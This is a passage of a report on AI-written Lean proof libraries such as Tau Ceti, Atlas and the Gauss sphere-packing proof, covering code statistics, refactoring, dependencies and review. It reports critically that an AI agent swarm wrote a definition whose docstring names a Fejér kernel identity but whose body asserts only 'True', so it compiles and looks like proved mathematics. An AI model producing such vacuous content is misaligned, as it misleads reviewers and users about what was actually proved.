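| PhysLib | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 31% |
| FormalFrontier | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% | 54% |
| Tau Ceti | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 44% |
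| CSLib Frontier | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% | 44% |
| Atlas | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% | 47% |
| Mathlib's Archive and Counterexamples | 0.89 | not given | 6.4% | 3.3% | 19% |

Inline claims are facts that a proof introduces with `have` or the similar keyword `suffices`. The AI-written libraries contain 0.81 to 3.22 of them per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written ones. In Atlas, which Meta made from textbooks, nearly 20% of theorems have five or more inline claims, compared with under 1% in Mathlib. The median proof is 22 to 49 tokens long in the AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in the human-written ones.

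The AI systems also divide up the work differently, mainly because they tend to prove inline a fact that a Mathlib author would more often make into a lemma. Their libraries contain 12 to 21 new inline facts per hundred proof steps, compared with 6 to 8 in the human-written libraries. The number of steps per declaration differs less, at 6.8 to 15.8 in the AI libraries and 4.6 to 8.5 in the human-written ones.

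Instances let Lean apply general theorems automatically. For example, an instance declaring that the integers form a ring makes every theorem about rings available for them. The AI-written libraries register fewer instances, so users more often have to make these connections by hand. These libraries also have more theorems with many explicit arguments, which users must type out because the author has not let Lean infer them.

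The evidence on reuse is mixed. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, more than half the text belongs to declarations used exactly once in the library, often in long chains of lemmas. But Tau Ceti's share is about the same as PhysLib's, and FormalFrontier's is slightly lower. Mathlib has the largest share of declarations that are never used within the library, because a reference library includes results for its readers.

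These figures also don't show that AI systems generally neglect interfaces. According to Asher and Pellegrino's appendix, 57 per cent of definitions in Mathlib have fewer than three theorems about them, compared with 30 per cent in Tau Ceti, and the other AI-written libraries are also below Mathlib. Having many theorems doesn't make an interface good, but the appendix also counts how often proofs explicitly unfold a definition. Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier do so about once per hundred theorems, like Mathlib, while CSLib Frontier and Atlas do so at least ten times as often.

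People wrote and reviewed the one-off proofs, yet these proofs have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. An author who only wants to prove one theorem has little reason to prepare lemmas for others, so purpose may explain part of what looks like an effect of machine authorship. It can hardly explain all of it, since Atlas has more than three times as many inline claims as the one-off proofs. Tau Ceti's founders also meant it to be a reusable library, so it is not reassuring that its proofs resemble one-off ones. The one-off proofs are close to the human-written libraries on instances, private declarations and explicit arguments.

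Asher and Pellegrino name several other limits. The number of inline claims per theorem varies by subject, from 0.03 to 0.52 across Mathlib's own areas. Mathlib has had years of refactoring, and the other libraries are younger. Every `have` counts equally, whether it takes one line or fifty. They have not tested whether refactoring a library moves these statistics in the expected direction. They also computed several dozen statistics and reported those that best illustrated the differences, which tends to make the gap look larger than it is.

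CSLib and CSLib Frontier are the closest to a matched pair, since both cover computer science and CSLib Frontier builds on CSLib. CSLib has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and 4.1 per cent private declarations, while CSLib Frontier has 1.61 and 18.7 per cent. But they too differ in size and aim as well as authorship. With only two smaller human-written libraries and four AI-written ones, the census can describe these libraries but cannot isolate the effect of machine authorship.

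### Private declarations

Other files cannot use a declaration marked private. According to the census, Tau Ceti has about 51,000 private declarations and Atlas has about 31,000, while Mathlib has fewer than 3,000.

Private declarations can help a reader by reducing the number of names a search returns and by showing which results the author means others to use. The author can also change or delete a private lemma without breaking anyone else's file. Fu and colleagues' system made a sensible division when it marked `seq_nonneg` and `seq_strictMono` private but kept public a general lemma about polynomial roots that it had extracted from the same proof.

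Private lemmas make little difference to an audit of one theorem. But a private definition can be one of the theorem's definitional dependencies, and the auditor then has to read it like any other. Asher and Pellegrino's percentages combine lemmas and definitions, so they don't show how often this happens.

Privacy does more harm to people who extend the library. Suppose a second file needs the fact in `seq_strictMono`. Its author cannot import the lemma and so has to prove it again, probably as another private lemma. Lean would report a clash if a file imported two public lemmas with the same name, but private names never clash, so the duplicates go unnoticed. When more than a third of a library's declarations are private, someone looking for an existing result cannot use much of what is there.

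The number of private declarations that duplicate one another is unknown. A simple test would be to make them all public in a copy of the library and look for matching statements. If there were few matches, the high share of private declarations would mostly reflect good code organization.

### Finding duplicates

Exact duplicates are rare. Asher and Pellegrino report that 2 per cent of theorems in Mathlib are stated twice, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in the AI-written libraries. This measure presumably covers only statements that match symbol for symbol, or nearly so.

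A duplicate is harder to detect when it is less general than the existing version. Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026) contains an example from the sphere-packing proof by Gauss, Math, Inc.'s AI system. Chris Birkbeck, one of the human project's leaders, noticed that Gauss had defined the "cusp width" of a group of matrices and proved some basic lemmas about it. Mathlib already had this notion under another name. Its version covers groups of invertible 2 × 2 real matrices, whereas Gauss's covers only certain groups of integer matrices. Because the names and types differ, comparing the text of the two definitions would not have matched them.

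Lean's `exact?` command can help find new theorems that a library already covers. It searches the imported libraries for a single result that proves the current goal. If it succeeds on a new theorem, that theorem is a duplicate or a special case of an existing result. A person still has to decide whether to keep it, since libraries include some special cases for convenience. Duplicate definitions are harder to identify, because someone first has to suspect that two definitions agree, then state and prove that they do.

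Language models can propose candidates for refactoring. Rémy Degenne and Kim Morrison's quality indicators for Lean libraries, which Asher and Pellegrino discuss, use a language model to flag duplicated material and unnecessary hypotheses. The model checks one declaration or one file at a time, so it probably misses many duplicates in distant files.

Other programs look for repetition inside proofs. Fu and colleagues describe a method by Xin and others that graphs how the steps of a proof depend on one another, finds patterns that recur across many such graphs, and turns them into new tactics. They also describe REFACTOR, a neural network that learned to pick out reusable parts of proofs in the proof assistant Metamath. Its results tend to be as specific as the fragments they come from, but removing a duplicate well usually also requires finding a more general statement that covers both copies.

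### Shortening a proof and clarifying it

Automated refactoring is easier to check for proofs than for ordinary software. If a program rewrites a proof but leaves the statement and all existing definitions unchanged, the kernel can confirm that the new proof establishes the same theorem. If the program changes definitions, the kernel can't confirm this, because the theorem may then mean something else.

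The simplest goal for such a program is to make proofs shorter, which Lean users call "golfing". Length is easy to measure, and nobody has to judge the results. According to Fu and colleagues, ProofOptimizer (Gu et al., 2025) trains language models on examples filtered by length and then uses reinforcement learning that rewards shorter proofs.

But a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. One call to a powerful tactic can replace twenty lines that a person could have followed. Shortening can also remove useful material. After Gauss finished the sphere-packing proof, Math, Inc. ran a golfing pass over it, which deleted a general result on modular forms because the main theorem didn't need it. The human team had listed this result as a corollary in their blueprint and wanted it to go into Mathlib eventually. The company restored it when Birkbeck asked.

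Fu and colleagues designed Proof-Refactor to clarify proofs instead. It runs four separate sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, and only the Lean file passes from one session to the next:

1. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the proof and suggests fragments to extract. A custom tool turns each fragment into a temporary theorem and drops the variables it doesn't use.
2. Claude groups similar fragments, and Gemini proposes more general lemmas to cover them. Claude reviews the proposals.
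3. Claude proves the temporary theorems and the new lemmas.
4. Claude rewrites the original proof to use the new lemmas, and deletes the temporary theorems.

The design phase matters most, as another Putnam problem shows. The task is to prove that for any sequence *K*₀, *K*₁, *K*₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals lies inside none of them. The proof uses, for each *n*, a rational *qₙ* within 1/(*n* + 1) of 0 but outside *Kₙ*. The set consisting of 0 and all the *qₙ* is compact but lies inside none of the *Kₙ*.

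The original AI-written proof takes 86 lines, many of which show from first principles that this last set is compact. A competing refactoring command for Claude Code moved that passage almost unchanged into a lemma about this particular set, and reduced the file to 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead proved a general lemma that a sequence converges to *x* if its *n*th term always lies within 1/(*n* + 1) of *x*. Mathlib already has the theorem that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the new lemma made the long passage unnecessary. The result has 52 lines, and both of its new lemmas could be useful elsewhere.

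On 96 problems from the benchmark PutnamBench, Proof-Refactor averaged 4.19 out of 5 and the competing command averaged 3.75. The largest gain was in the quality of the lemmas' statements, from 3.46 to 4.14. On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, Proof-Refactor averaged 4.27 and the competing command 3.96, even though Proof-Refactor removed only 4.5 per cent of the words and the competing command removed 8.3 per cent. These scores support the distinction between shortening and clarifying, but they come from an AI judge that Fu and colleagues told not to reward length reduction by itself.

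The judge's scores are only moderately reliable. On 28 problems, human reviewers using the same criteria agreed with the judge on the better of the two refactorings 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate test on some of the problems, Proof-Refactor lost 52.2 per cent of its comparisons and won 39.1 per cent, although its average score was higher. Fu and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the original proofs, but several of the score differences are identical to those they report elsewhere for the competing command, so it is unclear what Proof-Refactor lost to. Without Gemini's help, it lost 69.6 per cent.

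Proof-Refactor has also worked only on single files, to which it adds lemmas. It cannot change a definition, merge duplicates across a library or move material between files. A library maintainer's refactoring consists largely of these tasks, which are also the most likely to break other people's proofs.

### The sphere-packing project

In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began to formalise Viazovska's proof that the E8 lattice gives the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) that the project was meant to produce a readable, maintainable and reusable proof, with infrastructure for later work.

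According to the Sphere Packing Project's own history, Math, Inc. filled 30 gaps in the project's code late in 2025 and began to submit some of the results. Then the submissions stopped, and the team assumed the company had lost interest. On 30 January 2026 the company's chief executive met Hariharan and revealed that Gauss had finished the whole proof. Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned for a student to write an undergraduate thesis on part of the work. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. conceded that the company had not fully considered the consequences.

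The team reviewed the code privately before the joint announcement. They confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for metaprogramming tricks and ran the proof through a separate checking program. These checks showed that the theorem was proved, but not that the code was fit for the library they wanted.

Gauss took five days to expand the project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000. A further automated pass cut this to 60,000, which Hariharan and colleagues say was harder than generating the proof. Poiroux co-wrote the paper, so the company's side shares this assessment.

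They report that Gauss repeated similar passages where a person would have written a lemma. Some of its proofs were hundreds of lines long, which made them slow to compile and hard to repair. It also proved trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, and special cases of theorems already in Mathlib as separate results.

Gauss also introduced many small definitions with little or no interface. Birkbeck had another AI system count them, and it found 161. Most were basic, such as a name for the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Buzzard pointed out that such a definition can make work harder, because the only way to prove anything about it is to unfold it. Birkbeck suggested that constantly unfolding definitions may not be a problem for an AI system. If so, a system working alone has little reason to write an interface, though a human reader has to learn 161 extra names.

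Loeffler (2026), in *Formalizing modular forms*, judged the code less harshly than some, calling its quality "not brilliant (but not terrible either)". The project's history describes the code as impressive for its scale but below the team's standards. In spring 2026 the team still intended to refactor and generalise it, and held weekly sessions for volunteers who wanted to help.

By October the team had changed its plan and thrown away the generated code. Avigad and colleagues report this. They don't maintain the project, but Jeremy Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate and is well placed to know. They also conclude that Gauss's proof contributed nothing to mathematics beyond demonstrating the technology. This seems too harsh, because the proof included the result on modular forms that the team wanted for Mathlib.

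Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) acknowledges that organising and maintaining formal proofs is harder than producing them. The company promised to work with the maintainers to keep the code usable. It had already used Gauss to refactor the code Gauss had written, including the 24-dimensional case, which cut the number of lines by more than half. Even after such refactoring, the eight-dimensional part had the faults that Hariharan and colleagues list, including missing interfaces and lemmas that were not general enough.

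Discarding working code makes sense when an AI system can write a new proof in days. People cleaning up 60,000 lines have to work out what each piece is for before they can improve it. Starting again instead requires good definitions, a clear plan and lemmas of the right generality, and the team already had much of this. Its members had written all the key definitions and the blueprint before Gauss began, and Gauss had relied on both.

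## Dependencies and breaking changes

The sphere-packing team could throw away 60,000 lines of code because hardly anyone had built on them. The maintainers of a widely used library can't change code so freely, because changing a definition or even a name can break proofs in files they have never opened, and somebody has to repair them. How much breaks depends on which files and declarations rely on the changed declaration.

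### Imports and declarations

A Lean file starts with `import` lines that name the other files it needs. The import graph has a node for each file and an arrow from each file to every file it imports. The declaration graph is finer, with a node for each declaration and an arrow from it to each other declaration that its statement, proof or definition uses.

The small library of primes from an earlier section could consist of these three files:

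```
Prime.lean       imports nothing            IsPrime, PrimeNumber, …
Factorial.lean   imports nothing            factorial, factorial_pos
Euclid.lean      imports Prime, Factorial   no_largest_prime, …
```

Suppose that 300 other files on number theory import `Prime.lean`. When someone edits a file, Lean traditionally rebuilds it and every file that imports it, directly or through other files. Only `Euclid.lean` depends on `Factorial.lean`, so when someone edits `Factorial.lean`, Lean rebuilds just those two files. Now a contributor adds a lemma to `Prime.lean` stating that there are arbitrarily long runs of consecutive numbers without a prime. The proof uses factorials, so the contributor also adds `import Factorial`. From then on, any edit to `Factorial.lean` makes Lean rebuild 303 files, although the 300 files on number theory never mention factorials. The contributor could have avoided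 this by putting the lemma in `Euclid.lean`.

The new import can also bring in notation, instances and metaprograms that affect how Lean interprets every file downstream. The older theorems keep the same dependencies in the declaration graph, but anyone who checks one of the 300 files for hostile code, or reads its source without using Lean to look up what each symbol stands for, now has to take `Factorial.lean` and all its imports into account.

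Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted both graphs from Mathlib as it stood on 2 February 2026. The import graph had 7,563 files and 23,570 arrows. The declaration graph had 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million arrows, or about 27 per declaration. *TheoremGraph* (2026) gives 351,397 declarations, but it combines several versions of Mathlib, so the difference doesn't measure growth. Lean inserted 74.2 per cent of the declaration graph's arrows automatically, for example to settle which addition a plus sign stands for. The source code doesn't show these arrows, so an auditor needs Lean to find everything a statement depends on.

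Files typically use very little of what they import, with a median of 1.6 per cent according to Li and colleagues. Much of the unused material is hard to avoid because authors can only import whole files. They also often import a file for what it imports in turn. About 92.2 per cent of dependencies between declarations in different files run through a chain of imports rather than a direct import.

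Another 17.5 per cent of imports are redundant, because the same file is already available by another route. These imports don't seem to slow builds, although Li and colleagues blame them, because deleting one leaves the same files available and Lean still has to build them in the same order. The length of the longest import chain matters more. In Mathlib it is over 150 files, which Lean has to build one after another however many processors it has. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that a large server built all of Mathlib in nine and a half minutes, with about 23 processor cores busy on average.

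### Cutting back imports

Mathlib's maintainers have long used `shake`, a tool by Mario Carneiro that finds unused imports. It stopped working when Mathlib changed its import rules in November 2025, and a replacement followed in January. Morrison (2026), in *shake*, describes a file that no longer built after the new tool had cleaned up Mathlib's imports, although it looked fine in the editor. The tool had removed the import that supplied a named set of simplification rules. The editor loads more data than an ordinary build does, so the error appeared only in the build.

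If only the second half of a file needs a large import, an author can split the file. *The minImports linter* describes a tool that helps with this by reporting each point where a file starts to need more imports. Tau Ceti rejects new files of more than 1,250 lines. But splitting a file creates work for others. In *lake exe shake --fix is broken*, a discussion started by Dillies (2025), Buzzard reported that after Mathlib split some files, he had to remove imports by hand from 12 files in his Fermat project.

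Some users avoid such trouble by writing `import Mathlib`, which makes the whole library available, but this can slow their work. In *import Mathlib slows down loading*, Dillies (2024) found work on the Fermat project painfully slow until he and a colleague removed that line from every file that theirs depended on.

Mathlib also restricts dependencies between areas. According to Baanen and colleagues, its `directoryDependency` linter warns about unintended ones, such as a file on elementary algebra importing one on topology. Complete separation would be impossible in an integrated library. Li and colleagues found that 37.1 per cent of non-redundant imports led from one top-level directory to another.

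An automatic comment on each pull request also shows reviewers whether any files now import more than before. Stoll (2026, *CI*) added a single import to one file, and the comment listed increases for more than a thousand files. This was a false alarm, because the program that generates the comment ignored a distinction that Lean had introduced two months earlier.

### Lean's module system

The Lean Language Reference's *Source Files and Modules* explains that Lean's module system divides each file into a public part, which importing files can see, and a private part, which they normally can't. Proofs are always private, and the bodies of definitions are private unless the author exposes them. A plain `import` makes material available only to the file that contains it, while `public import` also makes it available to files that import that file.

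In the example, the lemma about runs without primes uses factorials only in its proof, so a plain import is enough. If someone changes a definition in `Factorial.lean`, Lean rebuilds that file, `Prime.lean` and `Euclid.lean`. It can skip the other 300 files because the public part of `Prime.lean` has not changed. If someone changes only a proof in `Factorial.lean`, Lean rebuilds only that file.

Morrison (2025), in *Mathlib has moved to the new module system*, demonstrated the effect by editing a proof in the middle of Mathlib and rebuilding the library almost instantly. The memory needed to build or open Mathlib fell by 48 per cent. Ullrich puts the private share of Mathlib's data at 64 per cent. Adding a public theorem still forces a rebuild of everything downstream, because tactics that search the library might now find it and behave differently. The developers initially left almost everything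 except proofs public and exposed to make the switch manageable. It was still a breaking change, and Yaël Dillies reported spending two to three hours on conflicts in about 50 open pull requests.

Unexposed definitions can enforce the interfaces described in the previous section. If the body of `IsPrime` is private, proofs in other files can't unfold it and have to use the lemmas about it, unless the file is in the same library and uses `import all`. Lean can skip rebuilding downstream files when only a private body changes, but an auditor still has to read that body.

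### When a widely used declaration changes

Some declarations are used far more than others. In the graph by Li and colleagues, 44,487 declarations refer directly to Mathlib's definition of a category and 26,637 to the real numbers. But 44.8 per cent of Mathlib's theorems are not used anywhere else in Mathlib, though outside projects may use them.

Replacing the proof of a theorem doesn't affect the results that depend on it. Renaming a theorem or definition breaks every file that uses the old name, but doesn't change what any statement means. Adding a hypothesis to a theorem breaks some of the proofs that cite it. Changing a definition is more serious, because it changes the meaning of every statement that depends on it, including those whose proofs still work.

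Suppose someone changes `2 ≤ p` to `1 ≤ p` in the definition of `IsPrime`, so that 1 counts as a prime. The theorem `exists_prime_factor`, that every number from 2 up has a prime factor, becomes trivial because 1 divides everything. Euclid's proof of `no_largest_prime` may fail, since it needs a prime factor greater than 1. But the theorem is still true, so an AI system asked to repair the proof would succeed. The library then compiles again and both statements read as before, though neither is now about primes in the usual sense.

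Mathlib's maintainers accept a lot of disruption to improve the library. Mathlib once had a single class for ordered commutative monoids, which are sets with a commutative operation and a compatible order. Yuyang Zhao replaced it with separate classes for the operation, the order and their compatibility. Authors now have to write three assumptions instead of one, but when Lean needs only the operation, it no longer also searches through all the combined classes. Baanen and colleagues report that this refactoring cut the time Lean spends searching for instances by 20 per cent and made Mathlib compile 6 per cent faster. An auditor comparing the old and new text would find many statements that had been rewritten without a change in meaning.

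A proof can also break when nothing it cites has changed. The tactic `simp` rewrites a goal using all the simplification lemmas available at that point. If someone adds another such lemma to an imported file, `simp` may rewrite the goal further than before. The next step in the proof may then fail because the expression it needs is no longer there. Mathlib's `flexible` linter warns when a tactic with variable results, such as `simp`, is followed by one that needs an exact expression, such as `rw`.

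*Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (Bourke, Daum and colleagues, 2012) draws on two Isabelle projects, L4.verified and Verisoft. Each had hundreds of thousands of lines and was too large for any one person to understand in full. L4.verified took eight hours to check, so after changing an early definition, a team member could wait hours to get back to the proof they had been working on.

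The L4.verified team built a cache that recorded what each theorem depended on. If none of those dependencies had changed, the theorem was still provable and Isabelle could skip its proof. But the cache could not guarantee that the written proof would still run, because that also depended on which simplification rules were active. For the same reason, the team's Levity tool, which moved lemmas to files where more people could use them, had to replay each proof in its new place. Then Isabelle's internal interfaces changed so much that the tool needed a rewrite.

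Proof repair means adapting a broken proof so that it establishes its original statement again. This suits AI systems well because, as with refactoring, the kernel can check the result as long as no definitions change. Repair tools existed before language models took over much of the work. Tan, Donaldson and colleagues wrote one for Isabelle while verifying a protocol that keeps copies of data in a computer's memory consistent. Their proof needed dozens of revisions, and its more than 54,000 obligations were far too many to redo by hand each time.

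### Renaming one lemma

Renaming is the easiest change to automate. Under Mathlib's rules, the lemma `isEven_double` from the start of this report should be called `isEven_add_self`. If it were in Mathlib, a contributor would rename it like this:

```
theorem isEven_add_self (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩

@[deprecated (since := "2026-12-05")]
alias isEven_double := isEven_add_self
```

The change then goes through these steps:

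1. The contributor replaces the old name throughout Mathlib, since everything on the master branch has to compile.
2. The contributor adds the last two lines above, or has a script called `add_deprecations` write them. The alias makes the old name refer to the same theorem, and the tag attaches a warning and a date.
3. An automatic comment on the pull request lists the renamed lemmas, so a reviewer can check that none lacks its alias.
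4. Somebody upgrades an outside project that uses `isEven_double`. The project still compiles, but Lean prints a warning that gives the new name. The user can replace the old name by hand, or with a prototype program by Damiano Testa that Rothgang's slides *Growing mathlib* (2025) mention.
5. After several months a maintainer deletes the alias, and any project that still uses the old name stops compiling.

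In 2012, Bourke and colleagues wished for a deprecation mark that people would see where they used a lemma, not only where its author had defined it.

Renamed files need a different method, because Lean looks for imported files before it can print any deprecation warning. Mathlib keeps a file under the old name, and a linter shows users what to import instead. Neither method helps much when a theorem's hypotheses change. Baanen and colleagues point out that a program could in principle migrate old code through almost any change, but that in practice most of the adjustments users face are renamings or small syntax changes.

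A renamed theorem needs no new audit, because its statement is the same. But once the alias for the old name is removed, someone may give that name to a different theorem, which would make the auditor's notes misleading. The notes should therefore also record the library version.

### One library or many entries

In Mathlib, whoever makes a change has to repair everything it breaks inside the library before the change can go in. This makes changing a basic definition a lot of work, but it means that users can combine any two parts of the library. People with projects outside Mathlib repair their own code.

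The Archive of Formal Proofs divides the work differently. Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded it in 2004, according to slides published by EuroProofNet, a European research network. Its entries build on the libraries that come with Isabelle, which about 15 active maintainers can change. Authors choose their own definitions, and a change to one entry affects only the entries that import it. When a change to Isabelle breaks entries, Isabelle's developers and the archive's editors usually make the routine repairs and leave the harder ones to the authors. The developers and editors also have tools that automatically test how a change affects dependent projects. Such tools were still being planned for Lean in 2025.

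Contributors who write separate entries need much less coordination, but nobody has to make the entries work together. In *Accurate description of `mathlib`'s explosive growth*, a discussion opened by Rute (2021), Sébastien Gouëzel explained that there was no reason for entries in the archive to be compatible or incompatible. Duplication occurs even in Isabelle's own libraries. Wenda Li described two treatments of polynomials there that use different mechanisms for stating assumptions. They are logically equivalent, but someone who wants to use both may have to do considerable work to prove it. Gouëzel added that people would have liked to rewrite the algebra library, but the job was so large that nobody had done it.

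Carneiro drew the opposite lesson from Metamath, whose main library is a single file of about a million lines. He called centralised maintenance crucial for large proof libraries, although it goes against usual practice in software. Contributors can work individually in personal sections at the end of the file, but they are not supposed to use results from one another's sections until someone has moved them into the main part. The whole file has to check at all times.

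### Three ways for AI-written libraries to keep up

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib as closely as it can. Every hour a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has built successfully, and opens a single pull request to move Tau Ceti to it. The target stays fixed while AI workers repair whatever broke, and the system saves their partial repairs between sessions. The update is merged only after it passes the full build, an audit of axioms and a review. Ordinary pull requests may add at most 3,000 lines and remove at most 2,000, but these updates are exempt, so one update can rewrite a great deal of code.

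This keeps the library usable with current Mathlib, but an audit of Tau Ceti strictly holds only for the version the auditor read. The project always adopts Mathlib's design decisions, so a new definition in Mathlib can change the meaning of Tau Ceti's theorems, as in the example with the number 1. Users can stay on a tagged version that has passed a security audit, but that audit checks for dangerous code, not unfaithful definitions.

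An auditor could avoid rereading everything after each update by storing fingerprints of an audited statement and each of its definitional dependencies, computed from their fully explicit forms, and comparing them with those in the new version. If they all match, the theorem still means what it did. This resembles the L4.verified cache, but it tracks meaning instead of provability. Harmless refactorings such as Zhao's would cause false alarms, and someone would then have to reread the changed definitions or prove that the old and new versions agree.

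Under the merely-true proposal's rules, as quoted by thequantummilkman, each time Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would tag the current state of the library, update Lean and Mathlib, and delete every file that no longer compiles. They would then announce the deletions automatically, and anyone could adapt the files and restore them.

thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish. The import graph makes this likely, because a file can't compile without its imports. If `Prime.lean` failed in the example above, the 300 files that import it would go too, even if nothing in them was wrong. The blogger would prefer to put `sorry` in place of each broken proof and have an AI system try to repair it. That would keep the statements in view, and axiom reports would reveal which theorems rested on a gap. It would not help with a broken definition,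 though, since a definition with `sorry` for its body no longer has the intended meaning.

An audit of a deleted file remains valid for the tagged version, which anyone can still download. A restored file needs a new comparison, because whoever restored it may have changed a statement to make it compile. The surviving files also need one, because their definitions may have changed meaning even though they compile under the new Mathlib.

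The remaining option is to freeze a finished project. Clawristotle, a repository of research mathematics formalised by AI agents and people together, holds two completed projects, each a separate package with its own version of Lean. Verisoft similarly stayed with the 2005 version of Isabelle, while L4.verified updated about once a year. Bourke and colleagues thought that freezing worked well for projects with a definite end and that regular updates worked well for those that needed long maintenance. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* is a compromise for Lean. It collects independent projects, much as the Archive of Formal Proofs does, and keeps them all working with the latest Mathlib.

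Freezing is the best option for an existing audit. If nobody changes the project, Lean or Mathlib, every statement keeps the meaning it had when the auditor read it. The kernel also keeps its bugs. A project frozen before July 2026 still uses a kernel with the flaw behind the false Collatz proof, so a careful auditor would export the proofs and run them through a current checker. To use a frozen theorem alongside newer mathematics, a maintainer first has to make all the skipped updates and then check that the statement still means the same thing.

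## Who admits new material

Contributors have to follow a library's rules on names, docstrings, interfaces and imports only if someone can reject code that breaks them. It is best to reject such code before it is merged, because other files soon depend on it and every later change takes more work. Linters can block some of it, but a person or an AI system has to judge whether a docstring is true or a definition is a duplicate. In Mathlib, people make these judgments. AI systems make much of this judgment in Tau Ceti and Lean Pool, and Morrison and Commelin's merely-true proposal does without it.

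### Mathlib's reviewers

The Lean community sets conditions for code written with AI beyond a maintainer's approval. Contributors must name the tools they used and explain how they used them. This helps reviewers know what to look for, because AI tools make different mistakes from people. Contributors must also understand the code. Otherwise, according to the guide, they would leave the real work to the reviewers, and the pull request might do more harm than good.

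The community's guide adds that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that bringing it up to standard takes someone who can write Lean by hand. Models have improved considerably since then, so this judgement may be out of date. In September 2026, Mathlib still required disclosure and understanding for AI use, according to Lean Pool's comparison of libraries.

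Mathlib's maintainers also turn away good code that is outside the library's scope. New material should be something that mathematics departments teach or study, and it should interest the maintainers, who will have to keep it working. The community advises contributors whose work doesn't fit, and anyone in a hurry, to set up a separate repository that depends on Mathlib.

The Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, reported in a 2026 roadmap that the review backlog was about 300 pull requests and the median wait about two weeks (cited in Xie, Liu and Zhang 2026, *MathlibPR*). Far more pull requests were open in September 2025, but that count probably includes those the review queue leaves out because they fail their tests or are waiting for their authors. Even so, the Initiative identifies the queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

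An exchange from February 2026 shows what a human reviewer can catch. Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, told the community about a repository of some 28,800 lines, which a swarm of AI agents had written under Paris's direction. The mathematician David Loeffler looked through it and found definitions like this one, slightly simplified here:

```
/-- Fejér kernel identity. -/
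def FejerKernelIdentity : Prop :=
  ∀ y : ℝ, 0 < y → ∀ _x : ℝ, True
```

The docstring names an identity from Fourier analysis, but the code only defines a name for the claim that "true" holds for every positive *y* and every *x*. A definition needs no proof, so this one compiles without `sorry` or any added axiom. Other definitions stated a real theorem but did not prove it, and many of the remaining results were already in Mathlib. Paris replied that the repository also contained 981 proved theorems and lemmas, and that the roughly 240 unproved statements were deliberate. About 190 were known results for the agents to prove later, and about 50 were open hypotheses.

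Commelin, who is also a Mathlib maintainer but was giving a personal opinion, answered that such code is now so easy to generate that it isn't clear why anyone should spend time reviewing it. AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so a reviewer can learn very little from its appearance. Commelin wants people to try such code in projects outside Mathlib first. Paris thought if the community could describe "battle-tested" more formally, programs might assess part of the code's quality before anyone asked for a review.

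Using a definition does expose some errors in it. If a library counted 1 as a prime, proving Euclid's theorem would not reveal the mistake, but anyone who tried to prove that each number has only one factorisation into primes would fail, because 6 would equal both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Whether people find a mistake this way depends on which theorems they try to prove, and they cannot find one in a definition that nobody builds on.

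### The argument for a separate library

Earlier that month, Buzzard (2026) had proposed a thought experiment in *sloplib*. Suppose someone copies Mathlib and lets AI systems extend and maintain the copy, accepting proofs ten times too long and definitions without an interface. Would the copy collapse, and if so, how?

Buzzard argued for trying it because it could save time. AI systems were solving problems posed by Paul Erdős in Lean, but they could not attempt the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields, because Mathlib lacked the definitions to state its problems. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. People would need at least several years to write them, while AI systems might need several months.

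A separate library would also spare Mathlib's reviewers. Tobias Osborne, who was formalising physics and mathematics with Claude Code, produced 2,000 lines on a good day with a single subscription and thought it would be indecent to inflict them on human reviewers. At that rate, one person could match Mathlib's length in a little over three years. Bryan Wang added that people would generate such code anyway. A shared library would at least keep it compatible, whereas scattered repositories would diverge and be abandoned.

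Jireh Loreaux, a mathematician who had moved from research in operator algebras to formalisation, thought the plan was a bad idea. He said people could use the library to check results but not to learn or teach, nobody would have to find the right level of generality, and progress would depend on AI companies' money. Justin Asher disputed the point about cost, saying that formalising by hand is more expensive. Chris Birkbeck worried that nobody would bother to write a good version of something an AI system had already done, because they would get little credit for it.

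Martin Dvořák suggested banning public definitions from the library so that people would have nothing to vet. Loreaux replied that one can't get far without them. The classification of finite simple groups supports this, since it relies on thousands of lines of definitions.

Buzzard's doubts also began with definitions. Michael Rothgang had said that finding the right ones is the hardest part of formalising differential geometry. Buzzard then asked a cheap version of Claude to define a connected reductive group, a basic notion in the Langlands program, and it left out the condition that makes the group reductive. Experts had struggled with definitions too. Buzzard recalled that schemes and group cohomology had each taken three attempts to get right.

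Rémy Degenne wondered whether AI systems could prove much from definitions written by other AI systems. They can, since Axiom's system proved the classification on top of Tau Ceti within months of that library's launch. This is good evidence that a separate library can serve research sooner, but weaker evidence that its definitions are right.

### AI authors and AI reviewers in Tau Ceti

In Tau Ceti, people write and review roadmaps, which are mostly text files describing the mathematics to formalise. AI systems write the Lean code, open the pull requests and respond to reviews. A person who finds a fault can report it, but leaves the repair to an AI system.

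After a pull request passes its automatic tests, AI reviewers assess it against human-written rubrics. According to Tau Ceti's README, the rubrics cover scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, API design, generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation. Reviewers can approve the change, ask for revisions or block it. Their instructions are to look for misformalised and vacuous statements, and for authors who have only moved a difficulty elsewhere. The empty Fejér definition above is the kind of error they should catch.

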